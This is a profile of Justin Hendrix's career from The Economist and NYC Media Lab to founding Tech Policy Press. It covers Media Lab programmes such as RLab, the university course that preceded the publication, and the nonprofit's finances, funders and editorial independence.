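# Justin Hendrix: from The Economist and NYC Media Lab to Tech Policy Press

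## What did Justin Hendrix do at The Economist and NYC Media Lab?

Justin Hendrix is the co-founder, chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, a US nonprofit publication on technology and democracy that started in 2020. He is also an associate research scientist and adjunct professor at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. He previously worked on the business side of media, spending more than a decade at The Economist, the British weekly, and then about eight years at NYC Media Lab, a partnership of New York City, its universities and media companies.

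Hendrix took his BA at the College of William & Mary and later earned an MSc at the University of Texas at Austin, where he studied technology commercialization, according to his biography at Just Security, a law and security journal where he sits on the board of editors. His BA was in English and philosophy, according to the business directory The Org. Much of his work at NYC Media Lab was technology commercialization, which means bringing inventions from the laboratory to market.

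### The Economist

Hendrix worked on the business side of The Economist rather than reporting. He marketed the paper, ran its conferences and later tested digital products it might sell. The fullest account is NYU Tandon's *Justin Hendrix Named Executive Director of NYC Media Lab*, the notice of his appointment to lead the Lab. According to the notice, he directed brand marketing and communications and ran the events business in the Americas before his last job at The Economist.

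The notice credits Hendrix with a brand strategy that "helped double readership" and mentions advertising campaigns that won recognition at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's annual festival. The readership claim may be generous, since it comes from a hiring announcement. The notice gives no starting figure or period, and "helped" leaves open how much of the growth the marketing caused.

The events were what the trade calls "thought leadership," conferences that a company builds around ideas and prominent speakers. Hendrix developed Ideas Economy, a series of debates on innovation, talent, infrastructure and information. Participants included the business-school theorists Clay Christensen and Michael Porter, Elon Musk, and the investor Vinod Khosla. He also developed the Buttonwood Gathering, a global conference on banking, finance and economics. Its participants included Timothy Geithner,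 Larry Summers, Elizabeth Warren and Vikram Pandit, who ran Citigroup until 2012.

Hendrix also launched The Economist Film Project with PBS NewsHour, the evening news programme of US public television. The Economist's description of the project on Dailymotion invited independent documentary makers from around the world to take part. The two organisations would choose films together, and NewsHour would build news segments around them from March 2011 into 2012. A PBS NewsHour listing includes *My Perestroika*, about the last generation to grow up in the Soviet Union, and *Up in Smoke*, about slash-and-burn farming in Honduras. Hendrix set up the venture and the partnership, but his job did not extend to editorial direction. Morelia Film Festival's *Gideon Lichfield* names Lichfield, a journalist who had written for The Economist since 1996, as an editorial director of the project.

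Hendrix's last title at The Economist Group was Vice President, Business Development & Innovation, for the Americas. The appointment notice describes the work as "prototyping, testing, and commercializing new digital media business concepts", which in practice means building a rough version of a possible product, trying it on users and working out whether anyone will pay for it. The notice names no product that resulted, so the results of this work are hard to judge.

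Sources differ on whether Hendrix's career began at The Economist. Digital Content Next's *Justin Hendrix*, a speaker biography from a publishers' trade body, puts its start there. The Org, a directory, also lists a job as manager of economic development and conference training programmes at the Institute for Advanced Learning and Research. It gives no dates, but the job comes last in a list that otherwise runs from newest to oldest, which suggests it came first. No other source names the institute. In the summer of 2019, Hendrix told the podcaster Kent Bye in *RLab* that he had worked in media for his entire career of 20 years, "long ago in publishing" and then for many years at The Economist, which leaves room for an earlier job. The Economist was probably his first long employer, though he may have held a short job before it. Sources also vary on how long he stayed. Tech Policy Press'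 *Justin Hendrix* gives "over a decade", while Unfinished's *Justin Hendrix*, a conference biography, gives a dozen years, which would put his arrival around 2000, since he left in 2012.

Accounts of why he left vary in emphasis. Hendrix told Bye that he had become interested in technology, "especially in entrepreneurship and university tech commercialization", had taken a degree in it and had then started at the Lab. According to the Digital Content Next biography, he took the degree to understand what digital media was doing to journalism. The biography dates from after he had founded a publication, which may explain the difference. His studies and the new job overlapped, though, since the appointment notice still lists him as an MSc candidate.

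### NYC Media Lab

NYC Media Lab was one of eight initiatives the city announced in 2009 to keep its media industry competitive as technology and distribution changed, according to *Bloomberg announces NYC Media Lab* (Flamm, 2010). Mayor Michael Bloomberg launched it on 14 June 2010. *Mayor Bloomberg Launches NYC Media Lab* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2010) names the founders as the New York City Economic Development Corporation, Columbia University and NYU-Poly, the engineering school that later became NYU Tandon. The development corporation put in $250,000 to set it up, and NYU-Poly housed it in Downtown Brooklyn.

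Bloomberg argued that the Lab would introduce academics and media companies to each other. The city had some 100 universities and colleges and 10,000 media companies, and many of the academics were researching what the companies wanted to know, but the two sides were slow to meet or never met. The Lab promised at least ten roundtables between companies and academics in its first year, starting with one on online and mobile video that the advertising group WPP would sponsor.

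Hendrix joined NYC Media Lab in 2012 as director of membership. According to NYU ITP's advertisement for the job, *Membership Director, NYC Media Lab* (2012), the director had to sign up companies and universities and get them to renew, against targets for funding and for the number of corporate members. The director also matched companies with relevant researchers, helped plan events and handled members' special requests for information. The advertisement asked for at least five years' experience in membership sales or partnership building, and Hendrix was familiar with this kind of work from running a conference business.

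Hendrix most likely took charge of the Lab in August 2013. According to the undated notice of his appointment, he had been acting executive director "since the August departure of Roger Neal", the Lab's founding executive director. This can't mean August 2012, because Neal signed the same advertisement, which is dated 17 October 2012. August 2013 fits best because the notice still uses the name NYU-Poly, and a merger in January 2014 created the present engineering school. Hendrix was later confirmed in the post, probably before the end of 2013.

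Other accounts are less exact about this sequence. Technical.ly reported at the time of the appointment that Hendrix had joined the Lab in August as acting director, omitting the membership job. A biography for AWE, an augmented-reality conference, said he had been executive director "for the past eight years", and Unfinished also says he ran the Lab for eight years. Hendrix told Bye in 2019 that he had run it for seven. All three figures make sense if counted from his arrival in 2012. He headed the Lab, first in an acting role and then permanently, for about seven years, until 2020.

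Company membership was the core of the model, and the charter members were Verizon, Hearst, AT&T, Time Warner Cable, NBC Universal, ESPN and HBO. The consortium had eighteen member companies by January 2017, according to NYU Tisch's *ITP Group in NYC Media Lab Combine Program* (2017). *Justin Hendrix*, a biography from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, also lists Bloomberg, News Corp, Viacom and the digital arm of Major League Baseball as members. The New School, the City University of New York (CUNY), the School of Visual Arts, Pratt Institute and the business school IESE had joined NYU and Columbia by 2017, and Cornell Tech was taking part by 2019.

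Member companies got access to university talent through two main programmes. Seed projects paired a university team with a member company for a small piece of research and development. The Lab set up 20 of them in about a year, according to Digital.NYC, and presented them at an annual Summit alongside student work. A Summit programme from NYC Media Lab lists sessions on seed projects in data visualisation, automatic video annotation and the future of retail. Verizon used a similar format for a prototyping challenge and picked the topics (a world without phones, citizen journalism, the smart home and virtual reality). Fourteen teams won grants, and Verizon executives gave them feedback while they built their prototypes.

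The Summit was also a showcase for the Lab. In September 2016 more than 140 engineers, designers and other makers showed their work to over 1,000 participants, according to NYC Media Lab (2016). Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Engineers Take Top Honors at NYC Media Lab’s Annual Summit* reports 100 prototypes at a later Summit, where the $5,000 grand prize went to a Columbia team that had reconstructed intelligible speech from recordings of listeners' brain signals.

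The other programme was the Combine, an accelerator, which is a short course that helps new companies get started. Parsons' *Combine Accelerator Program* describes the aim as a "spinoff engine" for university media technology. The development corporation, the Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment and the member companies paid for it. Faculty and students applied with an idea, and the Lab chose the teams with advice from its members. Each team received $25,000 and then spent about twelve weeks finding out whether its idea had customers, mentored by executives from member companies. The teams pitched to those companies and to possible investors at a closing demo day. The Lab would count a new company, a technology licence or a hire as a success.

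Nearly 60 teams applied for the first round in 2016, and nine got in. The second and third rounds took nine and ten local teams respectively, plus a few from Taiwan through a partnership with an organisation in Taipei. The initial grant had fallen to $10,000 by the fourth round, according to NYU Tandon's *Tandon teams take the entrepreneurial stage*. A recruiting notice for that round on Gary's Guide (2018) put the number of earlier teams at 32.

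### From News Rover to Vidrovr

Joe Ellis and Dan Morozoff were doctoral students at Columbia, one in machine learning and computer vision and the other in neuroscience. News Rover was a side project they had no plan to turn into a company, according to Columbia Entrepreneurship's *Vidrovr Co-founders Joe Ellis ’17SEAS and Dan Mozoroff ’17GSAS, On Student Entrepreneurship* (2016). The software processed more than 100 live television channels, identified who was speaking and about what, and grouped the clips with related articles and Wikipedia pages so that users could search years of coverage of one event. Columbia Engineering's *SEAS Researchers Build Winning Technologies with NYC Media Lab, Verizon* lists the team among the nine in the first Combine. The team also won a Verizon challenge grant to match live news broadcasts with images and videos posted on Instagram, Vine and Twitter.

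The team already had technology that Columbia had patented, but the students lacked a buyer. According to a profile by the law firm Mintz (2019), they talked to executives, editors and producers during the Combine and concluded that owners of video were earning far less from it than they could. So they turned their tool for making sense of television news into Vidrovr, a service that indexed publishers' video so that publishers could find and sell it. Columbia Engineering reports that after the programme the company licensed the core patents and software from Columbia's technology-transfer office. The head of that office, Orin Herskowitz, sat on the Lab's oversight board.

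Vidrovr then raised $1.25 million in a round led by Samsung's early-stage fund and joined by Verizon's venture arm, according to Columbia Electrical Engineering's *Vidrovr, founded by EE Ph.D. student Joe Ellis, raises $1.25M* (2017). So a charter member of the Lab had given the team a research grant before investing in it. The Combine deserves only part of the credit, since Vidrovr also went through the Techstars accelerator and a Verizon startup studio, and won support from the advertising group Publicis.

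Vidrovr later moved away from media. Mcfarland (2022), in *VIDROVR, founded by EE Ph.D. student Joe Ellis, announces new funding*, reported that the company had raised another $2.5 million and was focusing on government agencies and large businesses. On 26 February 2026 CesiumAstro (2026), a Texas maker of satellites and communications systems for space and defence, announced that it had bought Vidrovr. Ellis now leads its work on machine learning. This was a success by the Combine's own tests, because it produced a company, a licence and later a sale. The benefit to the city, which had paid to strengthen New York's media industry, is less clear because a defence supplier in Texas now owns the technology.

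### RLab

The largest public project during Hendrix's time at the Lab was RLab, a centre for virtual and augmented reality at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The city wanted such a centre on public land, NYU bid to run it, and Hendrix worked on the bid. In 2017, NYU Tandon's *New York Works* announced that the city would invest $6 million and NYU Tandon would operate the centre. Under the announced plan, it would open late that year and directly create more than 500 jobs over ten years.

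RLab opened on 24 October 2018, a year late and in an unfinished building. The NYC Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment's *RLab* gives the city's investment as $5.6 million and names Columbia, CUNY and The New School as NYU's partners. It also raises the forecast to more than 750 jobs. NYU Tandon's release, *Unveiling RLab* (2018), describes these as 750 jobs "in the industry", which could include employers with no tie to the centre. Neither release explains why the forecast rose by half while the budget fell. The new figures work out to about $7,500 of city money per job, compared with $12,000 under the 2017 plan.

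Hendrix became interim executive director and kept his post at the Lab. The first programmes included a bootcamp for ten student startups, virtual-reality training at Lehman College in the Bronx and workshops for journalists at CUNY. A venture firm, Super Ventures, was to run a fund for young companies. At the opening Hendrix told Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, that RLab was not only about business but "also about answering real social problems", and that he thought of the technologies as a means to an end.

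Building the centre took much longer than the launch suggested. When Bye visited in June 2019, it was nearly an empty warehouse, though people were holding classes and meetups there. Hendrix said construction was about to begin on the 16,000 square feet, which a sugar company had previously occupied. Then the pandemic stopped work. In its July update, *The NYU Tandon RLAB Nears Completion!* (2020), MAD NYC, a firm on the project, said it expected the centre to open that autumn.

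NYU did eventually open a facility in the Navy Yard, but under another name, NYU Tandon @ The Yard. NYU Tandon runs the 14,000-square-foot space, which has a motion-capture stage, a studio that records people in three dimensions, and desks for about 60 graduate students. BK Reader's *NYU Opens AR/VR Studio at BK Navy Yard* described it as a new facility. It is very likely what RLab became, because the operator, site and field are the same and the size is close. The emphasis has shifted to research, teaching and production rentals, though, and NYU doesn't mention RLab or the startup fund in its description of the facility.

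It also doesn't mention jobs. Neither the city nor the university appears to have published a count of jobs created to compare with the forecast of 750, or with the earlier forecast of 500 over the ten years to 2027. A centre of this size, whose opening was delayed by years, is unlikely to have created hundreds of jobs directly. If the forecast meant jobs across the whole industry, it would be hard to test, because nobody set out how to separate RLab's effect from everything else that affected virtual reality in New York.

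By 2019 Hendrix was discussing the ethics and social effects of these technologies as well as their commercial uses. He told Bye that RLab had made ethics and social effects one of its areas of strategic focus, and that he hoped the people building the technologies would be "self-critical". He agreed with a conference panel that the industry could not settle these questions alone and that society would have to set limits. He had started teaching a joint university course on technology, media and democracy in 2018. In a later profile, TheBridge's *Justin Hendrix*, he called the Lab "a solid perch" for learning about new technology and said he still used that knowledge as a researcher and journalist. According to The Org, he started his research post at NYU Tandon in September 2020 and began leading Tech Policy Press the next month.

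## How did a university course lead to Tech Policy Press?

Hendrix and Mor Naaman, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, started the course Tech, Media and Democracy after the 2016 US election. Hendrix has since described it as the root of Tech Policy Press. The course probably helped him decide to work on the subject full time, but he was already campaigning over Russian propaganda on Facebook before the first class met. The publication also had a more direct predecessor in Protego Press, a blog he ran with the Texas entrepreneur Bryan Jones.

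### Tech, Media and Democracy

The universities presented the programme in 2017 as a defence of journalism. According to the Benton Institute's *Five New York City Universities Partner to Defend Independent Media and Journalism*, Cornell Tech, Columbia, CUNY, NYU and The New School would work with NYC Media Lab to study threats to the news media and look for answers in design, engineering and computing. The programme began with four panels in autumn 2017, with The New York Times, CNN, BuzzFeed and HuffPost among the planned hosts. Graduate classes began in spring 2018. Naaman told The Cornell Daily Sun, a student newspaper, that the organisers felt the challenges to democracy were growing, "especially in the sense of how the media is being attacked".

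More than 100 students from 14 academic programmes took part that spring. They met twice a week, once together and once at their own university, so each campus could teach the subject in its own way. They also joined two hackathons, short events where teams build rough prototypes. Journalism.co.uk's *Six New York universities partner to defend independent news media* lists four themes: technology that supports journalism, credibility and misinformation, the protection of journalists and media organisations, and business models.

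One team designed The Secret Club, a system that would save a copy of every new article on chosen news sites. If a government censored an article, it would send a link to the copy to a group on the messaging app Telegram. Another student, Will Davis, helped build a Twitter bot after the Parkland school shooting of February 2018. It told users how much money their member of Congress had received from groups for or against gun rights. A third project would have paid people to read an article sent to them, with a quiz to check that they had read it. Journalism.co.uk doubted whether that idea was realistic. None of the three projects went beyond a student prototype.

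Hendrix knew this way of working from the Lab, whose accelerator had sent teams out to look for customers. But the aim was new, as most of these projects had no obvious buyer.

Mark Hansen, who directs the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, taught one of the classes. According to Journalism.co.uk, his students produced "The Follower Factory", a New York Times investigation into the sale of fake followers on social media. This seems to give the course too much credit. The Times published the story on 27 January 2018, at the very start of the spring term, so most of the work must have been done earlier. Hansen also shared the byline with three other people.

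Sources differ on whether five or six universities took part, mostly because the number changed. The announcement named five, Pratt Institute became the sixth in 2018, and the 2019 syllabus listed only the original five. The course's website, Tech, Media & Democracy, refers to five universities but lists six institutions, two of which, the Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism and Queens College, belong to CUNY.

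Cornell Tech's *Tech Media Democracy* (2019), the syllabus for Naaman's section in the second year, is the fullest description of the format. It lists ten joint sessions on Monday evenings, a hackathon and a public presentation of the prototypes. The first Monday session was at The New York Times, with the paper's national editor and its chief technology officer. Later ones covered data journalism (at Columbia), the 2020 census (at The New School) and local news (at CUNY). On Wednesdays Naaman's students met on their own campus to study how platforms work and how to analyse data about them. The hackathon ran all day on a Saturday in April at RLab, which Hendrix was then running. Naaman wanted teams to include students from other universities, and the resulting project counted for 40% of the grade.

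By 2019 the course had also broadened. The first announcement had been about threats to journalism, while the new syllabus began with how the "information ecosystem" (roughly, everything that determines what people read and hear) affects the health of representative democracy. It also covered platform design, propaganda and whether poor people, immigrants and minorities are heard. The course still included journalism, but as one part of a larger problem, which is close to how Tech Policy Press would later define its field.

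### Hendrix's teaching posts

Hendrix taught the course at NYU's ITP, a graduate programme in interactive media, and at NYU Tandon. NYU's *Technology, Media and Democracy* describes the ITP version, subtitled "Addressing Challenges to an Informed Electorate". The Tandon class met once a week online and once on campus, according to NYU's *DM-GY 9103 Tech, Media & Democracy*. Both descriptions keep the early emphasis on journalism, including the shortage of money for investigative reporting and legal and physical attacks on reporters.

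The course continued after Hendrix left NYC Media Lab. In a January 2023 podcast interview with Parton (*Democracy in the Digital Age*), he said he had been teaching it for a few years with Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on digital culture and a professor at Queens College. He named the campuses as NYU, Cornell Tech, The New School, Columbia and Queens.

Hendrix is now a lecturer at Cornell Tech and an adjunct professor at NYU Tandon, according to his biographies at Just Security and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Neither biography gives his subject at Cornell Tech. It is less certain that he still holds his research post at Tandon. The Georgetown biography omits it. The Just Security one includes it in a sentence that repeats his Tandon teaching post from a few lines earlier, so that sentence may be left over from an older version.

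### From Protego Press to Tech Policy Press

Hendrix told Parton that Tech Policy Press began as a "side hustle". He and Jones were running a blog called Protego Press (the automatic transcript has "Protéger Press" and "Brian Jones"), and in 2020, during the pandemic, he decided to try to make it his main work. They wanted to create "a prototype of a media and community site" that would gather ideas from many disciplines. Hendrix had been building prototypes of media products since his time at The Economist, but he would run this one himself.

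Jones came to the subject from the advertising business. According to his biography at the Strauss Center, a policy centre where he is a senior fellow, he began as a corporate lawyer and then founded several technology companies. One of them, Collider Media, developed and patented a system that publishers used to manage data for mobile and digital advertising. Its customers included the music service Pandora. Through this work he learned how companies target people with advertising and collect data about them, and he later taught a class on propaganda and manipulation at the University of Texas School of Law. He also chaired Stand Up Republic, a nonprofit that campaigns for government reform.

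It isn't clear how the two men met, though they had several chances to. Both had studied at the University of Texas at Austin, and Just Security's *Bryan Jones* lists Jones as a guest author at the journal, to which Hendrix contributed regularly. Stand Up Republic also appears among the groups related to March for Truth, a protest campaign Hendrix helped start in 2017.

Hendrix has described the blog's content only generally, as "similar issues" to those Tech Policy Press covers now. The Strauss Center likewise describes Protego Press as a nonprofit concerned with technology and policy, and Jones as its co-founder and chairman.

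The nonprofit is older than the publication. Its Form 990 for 2024, the yearly return to the US tax authority, gives 2019 as the year of formation, Texas as the legal home and "Tech Policy Press" as the name under which Protego Press does business. The form is on Siviq, a site that presents data from US nonprofits' tax returns. Hendrix and Jones probably already had a legal body for the blog and used it for the new site, though Hendrix's account to Parton could suggest that they created the nonprofit in 2020.

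In a note in the same return, the organisation explains its blank columns for 2020 and 2021 by stating that it had no activity until 2022. This can't be true of its publishing, since Digital Content Next credits Tech Policy Press with more than 300 pieces by 100 authors in its first year. The columns are for donations, so the note may only mean that there was no income to enter. But that is hard to reconcile with Tech Policy Press's own account of its initial funding, which it says came mainly from Hendrix and Jones, with small donations from other people.

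Neither founder seems to have explained the name change in public. Tech Policy Press describes Protego Press only as "its earlier iteration". "Protego" is Latin for "I protect", which suits a blog about threats to democracy but doesn't make its subject clear to new readers. The simplest guess is that the founders wanted a more descriptive name. The ownership did not change. *Bryan Jones*, a later biography from the Forward Party, repeats much of the Strauss Center's text almost word for word, with Tech Policy Press in place of Protego Press. Jones still chairs the board.

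Hendrix left NYC Media Lab at about the same time. Steven Rosenbaum was the Lab's executive director by 22 November, according to Weisler's (2020) interview with him, *New York Is and Will Be the Future of Media*. Hendrix's new research post at NYU Tandon may have made the move less risky, since Tech Policy Press had little money beyond what its founders put in.

### How much of this was due to the course?

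According to Hendrix's biography at Digital Content Next, written for a 2022 conference, he found "clarity on what he wanted to do with the rest of his career" after teaming up with the other universities. He similarly told Parton that the class was "really at the root of the inspiration" both for getting involved in these issues and for launching Tech Policy Press. The two accounts are probably not independent, because speakers usually supply their own biographies. They also contain two separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

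The claim that the course got him involved doesn't fit the dates well. Hendrix and David Carroll published the essay "Confronting a Nightmare for Democracy" on Medium on 4 May 2017. Naaman later made it required reading, and the Cornell Tech (2019) class schedule lists it for a session on advertising, privacy and targeting. So at least some of the course's material came from work Hendrix had done before the first class.

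He was also an activist by then. The Nation's *Americans Are Taking to the Streets to Demand the Truth on Trump and Russia* (2017) names Hendrix, Jordan Uhl and Andrea Chalupa as the three founders of the March for Truth. They had become friends on Twitter and had never organised a protest. They wanted an independent commission on foreign interference in the 2016 election, and by the eve of the march on 3 June they expected people to turn out in 140 cities. Hendrix and Chalupa organised the New York march. The Nation doesn't mention his job, but InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, says the Justin Hendrix who moderated the group's online sessions on impeachment in 2019 was the director of NYC Media Lab.

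That October he co-wrote an article for Just Security arguing that Facebook should tell users if they had been exposed to Russian propaganda, much as a carmaker must notify owners of a defective part. He also started a petition, which had passed 83,000 signatures by 2 November, when US senators were pressing Facebook on the same point, according to Fortune's *Facebook Pressured to Notify People Who Saw Russian Posts* (2017). The petition page, March for Truth's *Facebook Must Inform Users How They Were Exposed to Russian Propaganda*, now shows 91,391 supporters and the word "Victory". But when Facebook promised a page where people could check whether they had liked or followed certain Russian accounts, Hendrix objected in *Mark Zuckerberg's Latest Fig Leaf for His Russian Propaganda Problem* that users would have to go looking for it and that it left out everyone who had only seen the posts.

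The universities had announced the course before the panels began that October, so its planning may have overlapped with some of this. Still, the election and the Russia investigations most likely drew Hendrix in first, which then led to the essay, the march and the course. His explanation to Parton partly supports this, because he traced the course to worries about social media and disinformation at the start of the Trump administration.

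The claim that the course led to the publication is more plausible. The timing fits, since the joint classes began in 2018, the nonprofit dates from 2019 and the publication from 2020. The subjects also overlap. The 2019 syllabus covered how the relationship between platforms, media, governments and citizens determines whose voice people hear, and Tech Policy Press lists the interaction of platforms, governments and media among its main concerns. The course and the publication also have a small personal link through Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher whose work was on the 2019 reading list and who now sits on the publication's board.

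Hendrix might well have started a publication without the course. He already had a blog and a business partner, and he was starting to write regularly about platforms regardless of the course. Just Security lists four of his articles from before the spring 2018 classes and eleven more from 2018, several of them about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Without the course, though, his publication would probably have been narrower. The course gave him several years of practice at getting engineers, journalists, designers and social scientists to work on the same problem, and Tech Policy Press depends on contributors from that mix of fields.

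## How does Hendrix run Tech Policy Press?

Hendrix is both chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, jobs that larger publications usually give to different people. As chief executive he raises money, hires staff and answers to the board. As editor he works with outside contributors on their articles, writes the Sunday newsletter and hosts the podcast. *Tech Policy Press* (2024), a directory entry from Civic Tech Field Guide, lists the podcast as The Sunday Show.

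The nonprofit's tax returns give a rough idea of how Hendrix divides his time. In 2024 it attributed half the cost of employing him to programme work (publishing, research and fellowships), 35% to management and 15% to fundraising, according to the return on Siviq. In 2022 it attributed 75% to programme work and 5% to management. These are accounting estimates, but the shift towards management is plausible because Hendrix was the only employee in 2022 and one of four in 2024.

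### What the site publishes

Tech Policy Press states its mission in its tax returns as "to provoke debate and discussion" on technology and democracy. On its website, it aims to "advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy" through journalism, expert analysis and public discussion, which is closer to advocacy. This aim doesn't commit the site to a position on any particular law, but it does give the editors a stake in the debates they host.

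Tech Policy Press has six areas of concern. The first is concentrated power, meaning how platforms, governments and the media interact and how this affects public debate. The others are the economy and labour, rivalry between states, the ethics of technology (especially privacy and surveillance), racism and violence, and elections.

Tech Policy Press' *Contributor Guidelines* separate analysis from opinion, which the site calls "perspective". An analysis uses evidence to explain a bill, a policy debate or new research and why it matters, while a perspective argues for what should happen. For example, an analysis of a children's online safety bill would explain what the bill requires, and a perspective might argue against passing it. The guidelines also mention reporting but don't define it. Much of the site's reporting seems to come from staff and fellows.

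Contributors send in finished drafts, usually 800 to 1,500 words long, written for readers who follow policy but aren't specialists. The editors turn away academic papers and anything with footnotes. They also ask writers not to call the United States "here", since the audience is global. Writers may use AI tools for research and drafting if they tell the editors, but Tech Policy Press won't accept articles written substantially or completely by AI.

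Tech Policy Press doesn't pay these contributors, although it tells donors that it occasionally commissions articles. Its four employees can publish more than 800 items a year in large part because contributors write for free. The 2024 return lists 500 volunteers, up from five in 2022, most likely because the organisation began counting contributors. The arrangement favours people who already have a salary. An academic, a lawyer or an advocate can often write for the site as part of the job, while a freelance reporter may not be able to afford to work unpaid. Some of those employers also have an interest in the policies under discussion, so it is important that the site requires authors to disclose relevant funding and affiliations.

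Some of the publication's writers and helpers come from other institutions. Hendrix announced in *The Aspen Tech Policy Hub Announces Partnership with Tech Policy Press* (Hendrix, 2021) that trainees of the Hub, which teaches technologists how policy is made, would write monthly articles. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *TPP Fellowship* offered up to three Georgetown graduate students the chance to work directly with the publication.

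### Growth and finances

Tech Policy Press published more than 300 pieces in 2022, about as many as in its first year, and its output then grew along with its income. The figures below come from the 2022 and 2024 returns on Siviq and the 2023 return on Intellispect, a similar site.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and podcasts | over 300 | over 500 | over 800 |
| Employees | 1 | 3 | 4 |
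| Contributions | $393,207 | $500,345 | $1,413,215 |
| Spending | $88,937 | $512,066 | $838,516 |
| Donor-restricted funds at year end | $309,793 | $11,215 | $713,861 |

Output rose by roughly 60% in 2024 and spending by 64%, so the cost per article did not fall as the site grew. The site spent about $1,050 per article or podcast, though that figure also includes research and fellowships.

Tech Policy Press had revenue of $1,440,636 in 2024 and a surplus of $602,120, but the money Hendrix could spend freely fell by about $100,000 to $181,316, enough for two to three months at the 2024 rate of spending. Restricted funds, which a nonprofit can use only for the purpose or period the donor has set, grew by about $700,000. US nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant when the donor commits to it, so much of the surplus was probably money for 2025 and 2026. Donors had yet to pay $350,000 of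 it at the end of 2024.

A filing rule may explain the puzzling note in the 2024 return that the organisation had no activity until 2022. Nonprofits with gross receipts under $50,000 can file a "postcard" return with no financial details, according to ProPublica's page on another charity, *Protect Me Project*. If Protego Press did this for 2020 and 2021, its accountants would have had no earlier figures to carry forward. The 2022 return on Siviq fits this explanation. Its prior-year columns are all zero, but it includes a $508 adjustment for an earlier period, which suggests the organisation had a little money before 2022.

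The 2025 return doesn't seem to be public yet. Hendrix signed the 2022 and 2024 returns in the middle of the following November, so on the same schedule he would have signed this one only a few weeks ago.

### Who pays

In 2022, foundations replaced the founders as Tech Policy Press's main funders. The Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, gave a grant, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, paid for a research project. That year Hendrix was also a Democracy Fellow at the Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's organisation, which supported his work on the publication. The fellowship may be why the 2022 return lists him as working one hour a week, which can't have been his real workload.

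Reset Tech, which works on technology and democracy, began giving in 2023. MacArthur, Ford and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation joined in 2024, and Knight gave again. All of these except the Silicon Valley foundation also gave in 2025, and Omidyar returned.

Tech Policy Press names its funders by year but doesn't give amounts, so these figures come from the funders' side. Reset Tech's return, also on Siviq, lists $550,000 for Tech Policy Press. Grantable, a database for grant seekers, dates this grant to 2024 and shows it as Reset Tech's largest that year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Tech Policy Press* lists $300,000 over two years from 2024, and the Ford Foundation approved $150,000 for September 2024 to August 2026. If Tech Policy Press recorded all three grants in full in 2024, they made up about 70% of that year's contributions.

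With so few large donors, Tech Policy Press could be in trouble if one of them changed its priorities. MacArthur has reduced that risk with a further $600,000 over three years from 2026. That is $200,000 a year, enough to cover nearly a quarter of the publication's 2024 spending.

### Editorial independence

Dependence on a few foundations could also affect the site's coverage, because these foundations fund research and advocacy on technology policy, and the site publishes people who do that work. In 2024, for example, Reset Tech gave $515,000 to the US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. An article by one of the institute's researchers would come from a group that shares a major funder with the site.

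Tech Policy Press acknowledges that this happens occasionally. It says that it keeps full authority over what it publishes, makes editorial judgments independently of donors and doesn't endorse donors, their products or their opinions by accepting their money. It also refuses business sponsorship, but it accepted charitable donations in 2024 and 2025 from DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. Unlike a sponsor, a donor doesn't buy publicity, but DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in the competition and privacy rules that the site writes about.

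These are reasonable commitments, but they depend heavily on Hendrix, who both asks foundations for money and edits the site. Tech Policy Press doesn't appear to have published a procedure for stories about its funders, such as handing them to another editor. The board's conflict-of-interest policy requires anyone with a financial interest in a transaction to disclose it and leave the room for the vote, but the policy covers business dealings, not articles. There seems to be no public evidence that a funder has changed a story. Influence over which subjects the site covers is more likely and harder to detect. Both MacArthur grants are for general operations, so Hendrix can decide how to spend them, but the foundation singles out the site's work on AI in its descriptions of both.

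Tech Policy Press could be more open about its finances. It tells donors that its public filings list everyone who gives more than $5,000, but the public copies omit the names. Charity Navigator, on its rating page *Protego Press*, also marks the organisation down for not posting its tax form on its website. Readers can learn who the main funders are, but have to look elsewhere for how much each one gives.

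The board has had the same five voting members since at least 2022, and Hendrix is not one of them. The members are Jones, the chairman; Renée DiResta; John Borthwick, who founded the New York technology investment firm Betaworks; Desmond Patton, who studies social media and violence; and Courtney Radsch, who writes on press freedom.

### The encrypted-messaging research

The Omidyar-funded project shows how a funder's interests and the publication's work can overlap. In January 2022, Omidyar Network had committed $10 million to private messaging, as it announced in *Keeping misinformation, hate, and violence from going viral* (2022). It wanted companies to keep encryption but change designs that helped false and hateful messages spread.

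The research began that September and took about nine months. Tech Policy Press worked with Convocation Research & Design, and the results appeared in *What is Secure?* (Hendrix, Sinders and colleagues, 2023). The team examined the security, design and policies of apps including Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and Messenger. They also interviewed experts and did fieldwork with abortion-rights activists in New Orleans and journalists in Delhi, two groups at particular risk from surveillance.

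They found that even worried users rarely knew enough to protect themselves. Many relied on "security folklore", and some had decided that no communication could be secure. App design was part of the problem. Telegram and Messenger did not then default to end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Only Signal had taken steps to hide information such as users' contacts and who had sent a message. The team recommended that other companies follow Signal's example and that governments not interfere with encryption.

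The report's conclusions on encryption and design agree with what Omidyar had already said it wanted. That doesn't make them wrong, since the team set out its methods and disclosed the funding, and many security researchers hold the same view of encryption. Omidyar was also mainly worried about viral misinformation, while the report was mostly about the privacy of people at risk. Omidyar's clearest influence was probably on the choice of subject. The organisation's 2022 return shows that it spent $55,000 on research, well over half of its total spending that year.

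### Fellows and staff

Tech Policy Press pays writers who aren't on its staff mainly through its fellowship programme, which started in August 2023 with money from Reset Tech. Its *Fellowship Program 2024* announced seven part-time places but profiles only six people. The group probably had six members, because *Fellowship Program* gives a total of 25 fellows from 11 countries over three years, and the later groups had nine and ten. In the first group, Carlos Mureithi wrote from Nairobi about Kenya's inquiry into Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, and Amber Sinha wrote a series on India's 2024 elections.

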